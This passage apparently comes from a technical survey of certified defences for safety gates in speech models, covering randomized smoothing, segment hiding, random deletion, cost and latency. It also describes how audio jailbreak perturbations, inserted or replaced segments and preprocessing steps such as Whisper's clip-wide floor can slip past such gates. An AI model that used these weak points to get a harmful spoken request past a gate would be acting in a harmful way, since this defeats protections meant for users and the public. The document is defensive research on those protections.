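Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) made the most direct use of the method on audio in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*. They certified a spoken-keyword classifier on one-second clips and an environmental-sound classifier on five-second clips, using 10,000 noisy copies of each clip. At σ = 0.02, they certified the correct label with a nonzero radius for 92.1% of the keyword clips. The median certified signal-to-noise ratio was 65.9 dB, so the typical certificate covers changes of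 up to about 1/2,000 of the speech's amplitude.

The amount of noise they chose explains much of that small figure. Their median radius was 3.2σ at all four noise levels and on both datasets, which is the most that 10,000 copies can certify, so the classifier labeled every noisy copy correctly for at least half the clips. Accuracy on keywords hardly changed as σ rose from 0.0025 to 0.02, and even at 0.02 the noise was about 34 dB quieter than the speech. Louder noise would probably have given a larger radius, but they did not test it. Environmental sounds were harder, with 65.5% certified at σ = 0.02, down from 68.7% at the lowest noise level. The median radius for these sounds was the same as for keywords but amounted to 72.9 dB, because the clips are five times as long and so have five times the energy at the same level.

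In *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025) certified a system's choice of speaker. Their base model turns a recording into a vector and picks the enrolled speaker whose reference vector is closest. They average the vectors of many noisy copies of the recording and compute a score φ between 0 and 1 for how clearly the average favours the closest speaker over the runner-up. This certifies the choice against every change to the waveform with Euclidean length below σΦ⁻¹(φ). Their standard test used three-second clips, 1,118 enrolled speakers, σ = 0.01 and up to 100,000 noisy copies.

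At that setting, the radii in their plots are a few thousandths. If the waveform runs from −1 to 1, as is usual, a change of size 0.004, spread evenly over a clip's 48,000 numbers, alters each one by less than one step of 16-bit audio. Raising σ increased certified accuracy at larger radii but reduced it at small ones. Korzh and colleagues note that a certificate for one recording does not cover another recording of the same person. Likewise, a certificate that a model refuses one person's recording of a harmful request does not cover someone else reading the same words.

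A gate could average a score between 0 and 1, as Korzh and colleagues do, instead of counting yes-or-no verdicts. The score could be the probability that the speech model opens with a refusal. This would use information that a count discards, but it might not certify more. When Korzh and colleagues applied ordinary smoothing to a fixed list of speakers, they got larger radii than with their vector method.

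Speech recognition is harder to smooth because the output is a sentence. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, found that 100 noisy copies of an utterance typically produced 100 different transcripts, so no transcript could win a vote. They voted on words instead, using ROVER, a program that the US standards institute NIST introduced in 1997 to combine the output of several recognisers. ROVER aligns the transcripts by when each word is spoken and picks the most common word at each position.

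The table shows the share of words that the recogniser DeepSpeech2 got wrong on unattacked recordings of people reading aloud. Without added noise, it got 9.7% wrong.

| Method | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| One noisy copy | 27% | 63% |
| Vote on whole sentences, 100 copies | 27% | 69% |
| Vote on words, 16 copies | 20% | 50% |
| Training on noisy speech, one copy | 11% | 16% |
| Training on noisy speech, vote on words, 16 copies | 9% | 12% |

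One extra round of training on noisy recordings removed most of the errors, and the vote removed some of the rest. For a recogniser that the developer can't retrain, Olivier and Raj cleaned each noisy copy with a standard noise filter, which lowered the error at σ = 0.02 from 63% to 33%. Such a filter does not weaken the proof if it runs after the gate adds the noise, because it then counts as part of the base model.

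They also proved a certificate for transcripts. If a single noisy transcript has a word error rate below some limit with probability p, and p is above one half, then the probability stays above one half after any change to the waveform with an L2 norm below σΦ⁻¹(p). They did not compute certificates for actual recordings, because each would have taken thousands of passes. The result applies to a single noisy transcript, not the one ROVER produces by combining several, and ROVER becomes impractically slow beyond about 50 transcripts.

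Even a low word error rate would not protect a refusal well. One wrong word in a twelve-word request is an error rate of 8%, but that word may be the one that makes the request harmful. A gate does not have to combine the transcripts into one, because sixteen noisy copies can produce sixteen votes to refuse even if every transcript is different.

### How loud the noise would have to be

Fang and colleagues jailbroke speech models with perturbations that averaged about 20.7 dB below the speech. Relative to the speech, these perturbations had about 180 times the amplitude of the median change that Park and colleagues certified on keywords. The gate would need far more noise to certify a change that large.

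Suppose the speech has a root-mean-square amplitude of 1. A one-second clip holds 16,000 numbers, so its length as a vector is √16,000, or about 126, and a change 20.7 dB below it has a length of 11.7. If all 10,000 noisy copies are flagged, the radius is 3.2σ, so the gate needs a σ of about 3.65, which makes the noise 11 dB louder than the speech. For the 4.8-second running example, the change has a length of 25.6, σ has to be 8.0, and the noise is 18 dB louder than the speech.

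This calculation combines figures from different tasks. Park and colleagues classified keywords and everyday sounds with a small network, while Fang and colleagues attacked large speech models on whole requests. The calculation gives the noise that the proof requires, but it doesn't measure how well a speech gate would work in that noise.

Measurements on speech models suggest that adding noise to the waveform would work badly. In *TELEVAL* (2025), a benchmark of spoken conversation in Chinese, background voices 5 dB louder than the speaker lowered Qwen3-Omni's score from 71.0 to 34.7 and Qwen2.5-Omni's from 58.7 to 27.7. The running example requires noise 13 dB louder than those voices, although it is Gaussian noise rather than speech. *AnchorPrompt* (2026), a method for making audio models more robust, treats Gaussian noise 20 dB louder than the recording as a case in which the model should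 decline to answer, because a correct answer is highly unlikely.

Longer recordings need louder noise because the noise spreads in every direction. Its standard deviation is σ in each direction, including the one the attacker chooses, but its total length is about σ√N for a waveform of N numbers. To mask one change, the gate has to add noise in thousands of other directions, and the base model has to recognise the request despite all that noise.

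Running the model on a million noisy copies instead of 10,000, with unanimous results, would reduce the required noise by only 2.7 dB. Setting the threshold τ to 0.01 would reduce it by 4.7 dB, but the noise would still be 13 dB louder than the speech.

The calculation can also start from the noise that models tolerate. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) reports that Gaussian noise 10 dB quieter than the speech has little effect on the overall error rate of the speech recognisers it tested. If a gate's base model flagged all 10,000 copies of the running example at that noise level, the certificate would reach 48.8 dB. Fang and colleagues' perturbations are about 25 times larger in amplitude than that limit. The factor of 180 therefore comes partly from how little noise Park and colleagues used, but a large gap remains even at a noise level that recognisers handle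 well.

The certificate gives only a lower limit on robustness, and known attacks need perturbations far larger than the certified size. Olivier and Raj's targeted attack succeeded against undefended DeepSpeech2 with perturbations 27 dB below the speech. Against their versions trained on noise, the perturbations had to be louder, at 14 dB below the speech for σ = 0.01 and 8 dB below for σ = 0.02. But these figures come from a single attack, which they adapted to the defence.

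When an attacker alters only a few segments, the noise required does not depend on the length of the recording, because the energy of the change depends only on the altered segments. Silencing a segment is a change with the same energy as the speech it removes. For a segment of average loudness, the change has a Euclidean length of √1,280, or about 36. Certifying a majority against it requires a σ of 11, which makes the noise 21 dB louder than the speech. Silencing three segments raises this to 26 dB, and silencing fifteen raises it to 33 dB. Replacing the speech with an unrelated sound of the same loudness adds another 3 dB, because the change then includes both the new sound and the removal of the old one. Hiding segments works however loud the altered audio is, so noise is worth considering only when the attacker has to stay quiet.

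### Noise on some segments only

An attacker may be limited in both how many segments they can alter and how loud the added sound can be, for instance to three segments with sound at least 20 dB below the speech. Hiding segments uses only the first limit, and adding noise everywhere uses only the second. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) uses both limits by choosing parts of the input at random and adding Gaussian noise only to those parts.

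For speech, let the gate add noise to each segment independently with probability q. If the attacker alters r segments, the chance that all of them receive noise is q^r. In the remaining share of copies, Δ = 1 − q^r, at least one altered segment reaches the base model without noise, and the proof subtracts this whole share from p, as it does when the gate hides segments. In the other copies, noise covers every altered segment, so the Gaussian calculation applies to them. The refusal is certified for every change to r segments that satisfies

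‖δ‖ < σ[Φ⁻¹((p − Δ)/(1 − Δ)) − Φ⁻¹(τ/(1 − Δ))].

Scholten and colleagues state this for a majority vote (τ = 1/2), but their proof also covers other thresholds. With q = 1, the formula is the ordinary Gaussian certificate. If the gate hides the chosen segments instead of adding noise to them, the formula reduces to the threshold condition for randomized ablation.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who may change three pixels by a total length of 0.35. Adding noise to the whole picture left more pictures correctly classified than hiding pixels did, but certified fewer. Adding noise to only some of the pixels, for example 85% of them, gave better combinations of accuracy and certification than either method alone.

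A majority vote requires q^r to be above one half. With three altered segments, at most about 20% of the clip, or 12 segments, can stay free of noise on average. The same limit applies when the gate hides the other segments instead of adding noise to them. With fifteen altered segments, the limit is under three segments. A lower voting threshold allows more segments to stay free of noise.

The next table applies the formula to three altered segments in the running example, assuming the favourable case where the base model flags all of 10,000 noisy copies. It gives the required noise level relative to the speech when the attacker's sound is 20 dB or 40 dB quieter than the speech it covers.

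| Threshold | Segments without noise, on average | Attack at −20 dB | Attack at −40 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0 | +5.7 dB | −14.3 dB |
| Majority | 6 | +7.5 dB | −12.5 dB |
| Majority | 12 | +15.7 dB | −4.3 dB |
| τ = 0.10 | 0 | +2.8 dB | −17.2 dB |
| τ = 0.10 | 30 | +11.2 dB | −8.8 dB |
| τ = 0.01 | 0 | +1.0 dB | −19.0 dB |
| τ = 0.01 | 30 | +3.9 dB | −16.1 dB |

Leaving segments clean always makes the noise on the others louder. Under a majority vote this trade-off looks poor, because leaving twelve segments clean raises the noise by 10 dB, to 15.7 dB above the speech, and the base model can probably make out very little in the noisy segments at that level. The gate might as well hide them and drop the limit on loudness. With τ = 0.01, leaving half the clip clean raises the noise by 2.9 dB, which may be worthwhile. If the attacker's sound is 40 dB quieter than the speech, noise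 on the whole clip is already faint enough for a recogniser to handle, so there is little reason to leave anything clean.

Mistakes by the base model also reduce the permitted change more when only part of the clip is noisy. With τ = 0.01 and half the clip clean, Δ is 0.875, so the gate can certify a clip only if the model flags more than 88.5% of the noisy copies. If the true share is 95%, the permitted change is less than half of what 10,000 unanimous copies would certify. With noise on the whole clip, the same share reduces the radius by only 28%. The method therefore suits a narrow range of cases, in which the attacker's sound is too loud for noise everywhere and too quiet to justify hiding segments, and the base model rarely misses a request. No one appears to have tested it on speech.

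### Judging the answer instead of the input

These certificates all apply to classifiers. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended smoothing to models that write answers. An attacker gives the model a harmful written prompt and a picture altered to make it comply. The defence keeps the text fixed, adds noise to many copies of the picture, and runs the model on each one. A second language model labels each answer harmful or harmless, and the certificate guarantees that the majority label stays the same under any change to the picture smaller than the radius.

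They tested this on the open model LLaVA 1.6 with σ = 0.5 and Gemma 2 as the judge. The average certified radius was similar to that of image classifiers. Some prompts could not be certified because the model gave mostly harmful answers to the noisy pictures. The average radius with 100 noisy copies was about half that with 10,000. The run with 100 copies took 2.8 seconds on four A100 processors, compared with about 1.6 seconds for up to 50 copies.

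The judge makes mistakes, and their proof accounts for them by assuming that the judge mislabels harmless and harmful answers at the same rate, e. If the judge calls a share s of the answers harmless, the true share is (s − e)/(1 − 2e). This is at least s whenever s is above one half and e is below it, so a developer can ignore the errors and still have a valid certificate.

Real judges may err more in one direction. Suppose a judge misses one harmful answer in five but never mistakes a harmless answer for a harmful one. If it calls 55% of the answers harmless, only about 44% are, and the defence would certify a harmless majority when most answers are harmful. An attacker who knows the judge would also look for answers that it misjudges. A gate in front of the model does not depend on an assumption about the judge's errors, because its certificate concerns the base model's own verdicts.

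Seferis and colleagues acknowledge that the vote also returns a label instead of an answer like the original model's. If a system then sent the user one of the sampled answers, it might pick one from the harmful minority. A gate avoids this by sending a fixed refusal message.

Their method could run on speech by adding noise to the waveform and judging the replies. Every pass would have to generate a reply, which takes longer than giving a yes-or-no verdict, and the loudness problem would remain.

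### Attacks on two inputs at once

Voice assistants often receive text as well as sound, and an attacker may be able to change both. Separate certificates for the two inputs don't combine into a joint one, because each holds only when the other input is unaltered. An attack that alters both can stay within each certificate's limit and still change the decision.

Delattre and colleagues solved this for text and pictures. Their gate adds Gaussian noise to the picture and replaces random tokens in the text. For each noisy pair, they calculate the ratio of its probability after the attack to its probability before. The worst possible base model flags the pairs with the lowest ratios, up to a total probability of p before the attack. The certificate is the total probability of those pairs after the attack, and the gate refuses if it stays above τ. With text alone, many noisy versions have the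 same ratio, which complicates the calculation. The noise on the picture breaks these ties, so a single cut-off separates flagged from unflagged pairs, and a computer can find it quickly.

They tested the method on LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter for pictures with text, and on hateful memes in which the picture and the words were each harmless on their own. They averaged the results across 100 examples for which at least one method certified something, with τ = 0.000046 and 10,000 noisy copies.

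| Certificate | Average radius for the picture | Average number of added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 3.99 | none |
| Text only | none | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The radius in the last row allows for one added token. The joint guarantee reduces the radius only slightly here, but the attacker can add tokens only at the end of the text. When the attacker could change tokens anywhere, the average number of tokens covered fell from 1.02 for text alone to 0.33 for the joint certificate. Delattre and colleagues attribute the low numbers to the prompts, since changing one or two words is often enough to make an unsafe prompt safe. Computing the full set of joint certificates took about 500 seconds per example on an H100 processor.

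The proof requires only that one input be a list of numbers with Gaussian noise added, so a waveform could replace the picture. The guarantee for a speech gate could then cover attacks that add a few typed words and a quiet sound. It would still limit the sound's total energy and still need loud noise.

*Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (ICML 2026) applies an idea close to partial noise to text prompts. It selects random subsets of tokens and adds Gaussian noise to their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside a language model. The certificate covers attacks up to a limit on both the number of tokens changed and how far their embeddings move. It therefore distinguishes replacing a word with a near-synonym from replacing it with an unrelated word, which a certificate that only counts tokens cannot do.

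The same paper handles text added at the end of a prompt by padding prompts with dummy tokens, so that an added suffix replaces padding and leaves the length unchanged. This would also work for speech. A gate could pad the 60-segment example to 70 segments with a fixed sound. An attacker who appended up to 800 milliseconds of sound would then alter at most ten segments without changing the recording's length, even if the added sound did not fill whole segments.

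Adding noise to embeddings is harder to transfer to speech. A speech gate could add noise to the 60 vectors that the audio encoder produces. If each vector had few enough entries, the noise would be spread over far fewer values than in the waveform. But the certificate would cover only limited changes to the vectors, and the attacker changes the waveform. To certify against changes to the waveform, a developer would have to prove how far a given change in the sound can move the encoder's output, including the vectors of neighbouring segments.

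## Where audio processing can break the proof

Every certificate that relies on hiding segments assumes that the hidden sound cannot affect the base model's answer. Levine and Feizi could take this for granted with pictures, but audio software can easily violate it. Write A(x, T) for what the base model receives when the gate keeps the set T of segments from recording x. The condition is

A(x, T) = A(x′, T) whenever x and x′ agree on every segment in T.

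Hiding pixels overwrites some numbers and leaves the rest unchanged, so the condition holds automatically. Speech software computes many of its values from several segments at once, or from the whole clip. If the gate hides segments after such a step, the altered sound has already affected the segments the gate keeps. Subtracting Δ is then no longer enough, because Δ counts only the versions that contain an altered segment, and the attacker may have changed all of them.

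### Settings computed from the whole clip

Many programs even out the volume of a recording before doing anything else. The open-source library Hezar has a function that scales each recording to zero mean and unit variance. Suppose a program scales each clip to a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1 before the gate hides any segments. In the running example, let every segment have an amplitude of 0.05, where 1 is the largest value the file can store. The attacker replaces three segments with a buzz at full volume.

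| | Unaltered clip | Three segments replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude of the whole clip | 0.05 | 0.229 |
| Gain | 2.0 | 0.44 |
| Amplitude of the untouched speech after the gain | 0.100 | 0.022 |

The untouched speech is now 13 dB quieter, even in versions where the gate hides the buzz. According to the proof, the attacker cannot affect 50.5% of the versions produced by a gate that keeps 12 random segments. But if the base model misses requests at this lower volume, the attacker can affect every version.

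Whisper, OpenAI's openly released speech recogniser, includes a less obvious step of this kind. This matters beyond transcription because audio language models typically use Whisper's encoder, according to *Whisper-AuT* (2026). Whisper's code takes the base-10 logarithm of the energy in each cell of the spectrogram and finds the largest value in the clip. It then raises any value more than 8 below that maximum to exactly 8 below it, which the documentation page *log mel spectrogram* describes as limiting the range to 80 dB. It then adds 4 to every value and divides the result by 4.

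Suppose the clip's maximum is 0 and part of a faint consonant has the value −7. The floor is −8, so it doesn't raise this value, and the encoder receives −0.75. If the attacker adds a sound 20 dB louder than anything else in the clip, the maximum rises to 2 and the floor to −6. The encoder now receives −0.5 for the same part of the consonant. In an ordinary room, background noise may keep most values above either floor, so the practical effect may be small. But the proof can't ignore even a small effect, because any change in a neural network's input can change its answer.

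Settings fixed in advance do not spread a change in one segment to the others. The *Feature extraction* documentation for Lhotse, a speech-data toolkit, lists normalisation with means and variances from the whole dataset as one common option. An attacker who submits a single recording cannot change those statistics. A fixed ceiling could likewise replace Whisper's clip-wide maximum.

Similar steps occur inside neural networks. *Frame-Wise Streaming for Efficient Learned Speech Compression* (2026) points out that GroupNorm, a common way to stabilise training, computes its statistics over the entire sequence. The paper's compression system has to process live audio, so it normalises each frame separately.

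### Overlapping windows and attention

Whisper, *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* and Qwen3-Omni all use spectrogram columns that overlap in time. With Whisper's alignment, changing one 80-millisecond segment changes 11 columns: the segment's own eight, one before them and two after. A gate that blanks only the segment's own eight columns leaves some altered sound in the other three.

The developer could count neighbouring segments as altered too. Three scattered alterations would then count as nine, and a majority vote could keep only 4 segments instead of 12. Convolution layers widen the overlap further. *Voxtral Realtime* (2026) describes a speech recogniser for live audio in which each output of these layers depends on the previous four columns.

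Self-attention spreads altered sound much further. A self-attention layer computes each position's new vector as a weighted mixture of vectors from other positions. Whisper's encoder attends in both directions, so one altered segment can affect every position in the clip after a single layer. According to *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, that model's encoder uses attention windows of 1 to 8 seconds, and the whole 4.8-second example fits into the longer ones. Voxtral Realtime's encoder attends only backwards, over 15 seconds in each layer. An altered segment therefore cannot affect earlier vectors, but it can affect all later ones, so an attacker can affect the whole clip by altering the first segment.

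This rules out the shortcut of encoding the recording once and then hiding different audio tokens inside the language model. The audio encoder's vector for segment 20 may contain information from segment 40, and blocking attention to vector 40 does not remove it. The shortcut does work for text, where Cheng and colleagues hide tokens by blocking attention to them, because a text token's input vector depends only on that token.

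### Hiding the sound first

The gate has to set the hidden segments to zero in the waveform, separately for each version, before it adjusts the volume, computes the spectrogram and runs the encoder. Two recordings that agree on the retained segments then become identical lists of numbers, so every later step gives the same result for both. Clip-wide maxima, GroupNorm and attention across the whole clip therefore don't break the proof if they come after the zeroing.

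A developer can look for leaks by filling the hidden segments with loud noise and checking that the base model's input stays bit-for-bit identical. This test can reveal a leak but cannot rule one out, so the developer also has to read the code.

Resampling, which usually comes before the gate, also mixes neighbouring samples. When a file is converted from 48,000 samples per second to 16,000, a change at the edge of one segment can spread slightly into the next. The certificate should either count altered segments after conversion or allow for an extra segment on each side.

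Masking audio tokens can keep the proof valid if the encoder never processes the whole clip together. A gate could cut the waveform into five blocks of 12 segments, encode each block separately with no shared normalisation, and pass only some of the blocks' vectors to the language model. Each vector would then depend on only one block, so hiding a block's vectors would hide all of its audio. But the encoder would lose the context across block borders, which it relied on in training.

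### Silence or a "missing" marker

The proof allows any filling that does not depend on the hidden sound. The choice affects only how well the base model performs on the remaining audio. Levine and Feizi represented each greyscale pixel by two numbers, s and 1 − s, which always add up to 1, and marked a missing pixel with two zeros.

They also estimated how much information about the original survives when the gate must certify one altered value in an ImageNet-sized picture. The version with missing values marked carried about 116,000 bits, compared with about 51,000 when random values filled the gaps. They assumed that all pictures are equally likely, which is not true of real pictures. Filling the gaps with average grey worked almost as well as the marker on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 77.7%, and the median certificate stayed at 7 pixels.

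Exact silence in a recording may work about as well as that grey, since microphones nearly always pick up some background noise. Synthetic speech is an exception because its pauses can be completely silent. Whisper's floor also makes true silence indistinguishable from anything more than 80 dB below the clip's maximum.

After a gate silences a segment in the waveform, it can also replace the corresponding audio token in the encoder's output with a trained vector that means "missing". This keeps the proof valid because the list of hidden segments comes from the gate, not the recording. Abrupt cuts to silence can produce clicks, which the gate can soften by fading the sound in and out, as long as the fade uses only retained samples.

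### The order of steps when the gate adds noise

Any processing after the gate adds noise counts as part of the base model, as with Olivier and Raj's noise filter. Park and colleagues tested how much routine processing at that point can change the classifier's input. They subtracted the clean clip from the processed noisy clip and divided the norm of the result by the norm of the noise. Without further processing, the ratio is 1.

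| Processing after the noise | Keywords | Environmental sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the root-mean-square amplitude | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Clipping to the range −1 to 1 | 272 | 231 |
| Peak normalisation | 351 | 351 |

Clipping also lowered the share of clips certified with a nonzero radius, from 92.25% to 80.05% for keyword clips and from 68.70% to 53.70% for environmental clips.

These ratios mostly reflect damage to the recordings. Park and colleagues' radii and signal-to-noise ratios imply clips with a root-mean-square amplitude of 1, so clipping at 1 removes a good part of the sound. The figure for peak normalisation does not fit their printed formula, which restores the clean clip's own peak and would keep the ratio close to 1 with noise this faint. One would expect a ratio of 351 from scaling each clip down from a typical peak of about 8 to 1.

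Park and colleagues stress that the certificates remain valid in all these cases, but a live gate must process the noisy copies exactly the same way.

Processing the audio before adding the noise is more dangerous. For their main certificates, Park and colleagues compute the gain once from the clean recording. A live gate has only the recording the attacker submitted, so it must compute the gain from that, and a loud buzz in three segments can change the gain for the whole clip. The radius would then limit changes to the rescaled waveform, not the one the attacker controls. Using the same gain for every recording avoids this problem.

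Adding noise to the spectrogram produces another kind of certificate, which covers changes to the spectrogram rather than the waveform. On environmental sounds at σ = 0.02, this method certified 68.42% of clips, compared with 65.53% for noise added to the waveform. The higher figure does not show better protection, because the two certificates cover different changes.

Park and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report which representation the certificate covers, where the noise is added, how they set the gain, and any processing after the noise. They also ask for the radius both as a raw number and relative to the signal. For certificates based on hiding, the equivalent details are the sampling rate, the segment length, the position of the first boundary, and every step before the gate hides anything.

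### Boundaries that depend on the sound

Dividing audio into 80-millisecond segments cuts words at arbitrary points. A developer might prefer to cut between words with an aligner, a program that estimates when each word starts and ends. Huang and colleagues do something similar in their malware detector, where a disassembler groups bytes into machine instructions. Counting changed instructions instead of changed bytes can give a tighter certificate.

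With speech, however, the aligner computes word boundaries from audio that the attacker controls. Noise over one word may move the boundaries of several others by a few milliseconds. The base model then receives slightly different audio for each of those other words, even though the attacker didn't alter them.

Speech detection can cause an even larger shift. Suppose the gate trims silence from the start of each recording, and the first five segments of a clip are silent. If an attacker adds a click to the first segment, the gate no longer trims the silence, and all the speech moves five positions later on the grid. Altering one segment therefore changes the gate's input at almost every position.

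Segment boundaries therefore have to depend only on the sample count, with a new segment every 1,280 samples from the start of the recording. The base model can still run speech detection on each version of the audio after the gate has hidden segments. It may not need to, since Voxtral Realtime learns when to output each word without a separate speech detector or aligner.

### Inserted sound

Dividing audio into segments on a fixed grid works when sound is replaced but not when it is inserted, because an insertion shifts everything after it. If a certificate relies on comparing recordings position by position, every later segment counts as altered.

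For text, erase-and-check tries removing every block of tokens, so one of the attempts restores the original. But added sound can start at any of 16,000 samples per second and last for any number of samples, so removing whole segments rarely restores the original audio. Trying every starting point and every length up to 240 milliseconds would take about 300 million checks.

RS-Del, the random-deletion method of Huang and colleagues, covers insertions without such a search. Its bounds depend on the type of edit. If the gate deletes each segment with probability q, and a share p of the shortened versions of the original is refusable, the share after t edits is at least

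- q^t × p if the attacker inserts elements,
- p − (1 − q^t) if the attacker replaces them,
- 1 − (1 − p)/q^t if the attacker removes them.

The bound for insertions holds because, with probability q^t, the gate deletes everything the attacker inserted and leaves an ordinary random version of the original. The table shows how many edited segments these bounds allow when q = 0.8 and τ = 0.10.

| Share refusable before the attack | Inserted | Replaced | Removed |
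|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 9 | 20 |
| 90% | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 67% | 8 | 3 | 4 |

In the last row, one five-segment word makes the request harmful, and the base model recognises that word from any fragment. Insertions are the easiest edits to certify against in this case because they leave the whole word in the recording.

Huang and colleagues' table of certificates describes the edits that turn the altered sequence back into the original, so an attacker's insertion appears as a deletion. Someone who picked the wrong row could claim protection against 20 inserted segments in the first case instead of 10. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the method, marks the direction with an arrow.

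These numbers apply only to whole segments inserted at segment boundaries. To cover insertions of any length at any point, the gate would have to treat each sample as an element. A 240-millisecond insertion would then count as 3,840 edits. Even with a perfect base model, a majority vote requires q^3840 to be at least one half, so the gate would have to delete 99.98% of the samples and classify the request from about 14 of the original 76,800. With τ = 0.01, it could keep about 92 samples, which is less than six milliseconds of audio.

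Malware detection tolerates heavy deletion much better than speech processing does. RS-Del still classified 96.5% of files correctly at the setting that gave a median certificate of 137 bytes, but 137 audio samples last less than nine milliseconds. Speech also depends on the spacing between samples, so closing the gaps left by deletion destroys the pitch and timing.

Random deletion also suits text better than audio. *CERT-ED* (2024) applies it to text tokens, where an inserted word normally leaves the later words intact. Transcribing a recording first would not extend CERT-ED's guarantee to speech, because altered audio can change any word in the transcript.

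*AdaptDel* sets the deletion rate according to the length of the text, because longer texts often remain recognisable after more deletion. An attacker who inserts words changes the length and therefore the rate, so the proof has to account for the rates before and after the attack. A speech gate that used a clip's length to decide what share of it to keep would need a similar proof.

If the attacker makes only one insertion, a gate could restore the alignment by counting segments from both ends of the recording. Speech before the insertion still lines up with a grid that starts at the first sample, and speech after it lines up with a grid that runs backwards from the last sample. The gate would join some segments from the start to some from the end and drop everything between them.

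If the insertion falls inside segment 20 of the running example, joining the first 19 segments to the last 40 gives the original recording without segment 20, whatever the attacker inserted. The gate can therefore certify the refusal if the filter flags all 60 versions of the original that lack one segment. A live gate would not have the original's length, so it would have to try several possible lengths. For insertions of up to 240 milliseconds, that takes about 240 checks instead of 300 million, and one flagged version is enough to refuse the request. With two insertions, neither grid lines up with the speech between them, so the gate would have to drop that speech as well.

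## How many model runs each method needs

For the 60-segment clip, a live request can take from a few passes to more than 34,000. The table compares four kinds of gate under three attacks, in which the altered segments may contain any sound at any loudness.

| Gate | One run of 3 | Three runs of 3 | 3 isolated segments | Versions of the unaltered clip the base model must flag | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
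| Separate groups, majority vote | 7 | 13 | 7 | all | exact |
| Overlapping windows of 12 segments, majority vote | 60 | impossible | impossible | 44 of 60 | exact |
| Masks, one alarm is enough | 20 | 1,140 | 220 | all | exact |
| Random selections, τ = 0.10 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 98.1%, or 98.7% for three runs | statistical |

When a method needs few model runs, the base model is usually given little of the audio in each one. Three altered stretches of three consecutive segments can touch six blocks, so a majority vote needs 13 blocks, each lasting about 370 milliseconds, or roughly one word. The random selections keep 30 segments when three are altered, but only 12 when nine are altered. The 220 masks each hide 15 segments. Hiding only three segments at a time would take 34,220 runs, while hiding half the clip would take 20.

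The table leaves out adding noise to the whole waveform, because that method protects only against quiet changes. A live majority vote would require running the model on a few hundred noisy copies, regardless of where the changes were.

### Certifying a test set and answering a live request

Certifying a test recording takes the same number of passes as judging a live one if the gate is exact, but the numbers differ if it uses random selections. The gate in the last row needs about 370 unanimous passes to certify a recording against three altered segments and about 510 against nine, though researchers usually run far more.

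Cheng and colleagues used 100,000 samples to certify text prompts. Their full set of experiments took about 450 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), or a little over two days on their eight H100 processors. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $1,350. They report that a live request takes 1.95 seconds at their recommended setting, compared with 0.85 seconds without the defence. A model with eight billion parameters cannot run 100,000 times in two seconds on such hardware, so live requests must use a vote over far fewer samples.

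Running the model takes up nearly all of the certification time. Delattre and colleagues needed about 156 seconds on an H100 to certify one example with 10,000 noisy pictures, or about 16 milliseconds per pass. The calculations for their joint certificate for text and pictures added less than a second.

Kumar and colleagues timed live requests on one A100 processor. A single check with DistilBERT, the small filter, took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds. With Llama 2, the procedure was up to 20 times slower for suffixes and up to 40 times slower for inserted blocks, so they stopped at blocks of 12 tokens and at three scattered tokens. Even DistilBERT took 28 seconds for six scattered tokens, which is far too slow for conversation.

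### From passes to seconds and dollars

*AURAL* (2026), a paper on faster reasoning in speech models, reports that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B takes about 50 milliseconds on one H800 processor to run the audio encoder and the language model's first pass over the prompt. The recordings averaged 15 seconds. A gate that uses only the first token for its verdict therefore needs about 50 milliseconds per version of the recording.

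A smaller model can be much faster. In *Accelerating Token-and-Duration Transducer ASR Inference*, Chatterjee, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the software that runs Parakeet, a speech recogniser with 0.6 billion parameters. On one H100, Parakeet then transcribed a single clip in under 4 milliseconds, and 95% of batches of 128 clips took no more than 55 milliseconds. The clips averaged about ten seconds, twice the length of the running example.

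The next table applies these speeds to the gates, assuming that both processors cost $3 an hour and are always busy, that the 7B model judges one version at a time, and that the small filter judges 128 at a time.

| Passes | 7B speech model | Cost per 1,000 requests | 0.6B filter | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.35 s | $0.29 | 0.06 s | $0.05 |
| 20 | 1 s | $0.83 | 0.06 s | $0.05 |
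| 60 | 3 s | $2.50 | 0.06 s | $0.05 |
| 220 | 11 s | $9.17 | 0.11 s | $0.09 |
| 400 | 20 s | $16.67 | 0.22 s | $0.18 |
| 1,140 | 57 s | $47.50 | 0.5 s | $0.41 |
| 34,220 | 29 min | $1,426 | 15 s | $12.28 |

The figures in the filter columns are optimistic because Parakeet only transcribes, and a safety filter would also have to judge the words. No one appears to have built a filter this fast that recognises harmful requests even when parts of them are missing.

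For a busy service, live requests cost far more than certification. Certifying 1,000 test recordings with 10,000 passes each on the 7B model would take 139 GPU-hours, or about $420, and the developer would have to repeat it only when the gate changes. A service with a million requests a day would spend about $830 daily at 20 passes per request, or about $47,500 daily at 1,140 passes per request.

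### A voice assistant with one second to answer

*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) recommends that a voice assistant start speaking within about a second, because longer pauses begin to feel disruptive. Detecting that the user has finished and transcribing the speech typically takes 150 to 300 milliseconds of that time.

Suppose an assistant runs on Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash and spends 300 milliseconds detecting the end of the request. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* gives a theoretical delay of 235 milliseconds before this model's first sound, which leaves 465 milliseconds for the gate. The same model can serve as the base model. It produces its first text token after 80 milliseconds with one request, and after 103 milliseconds with eight at once.

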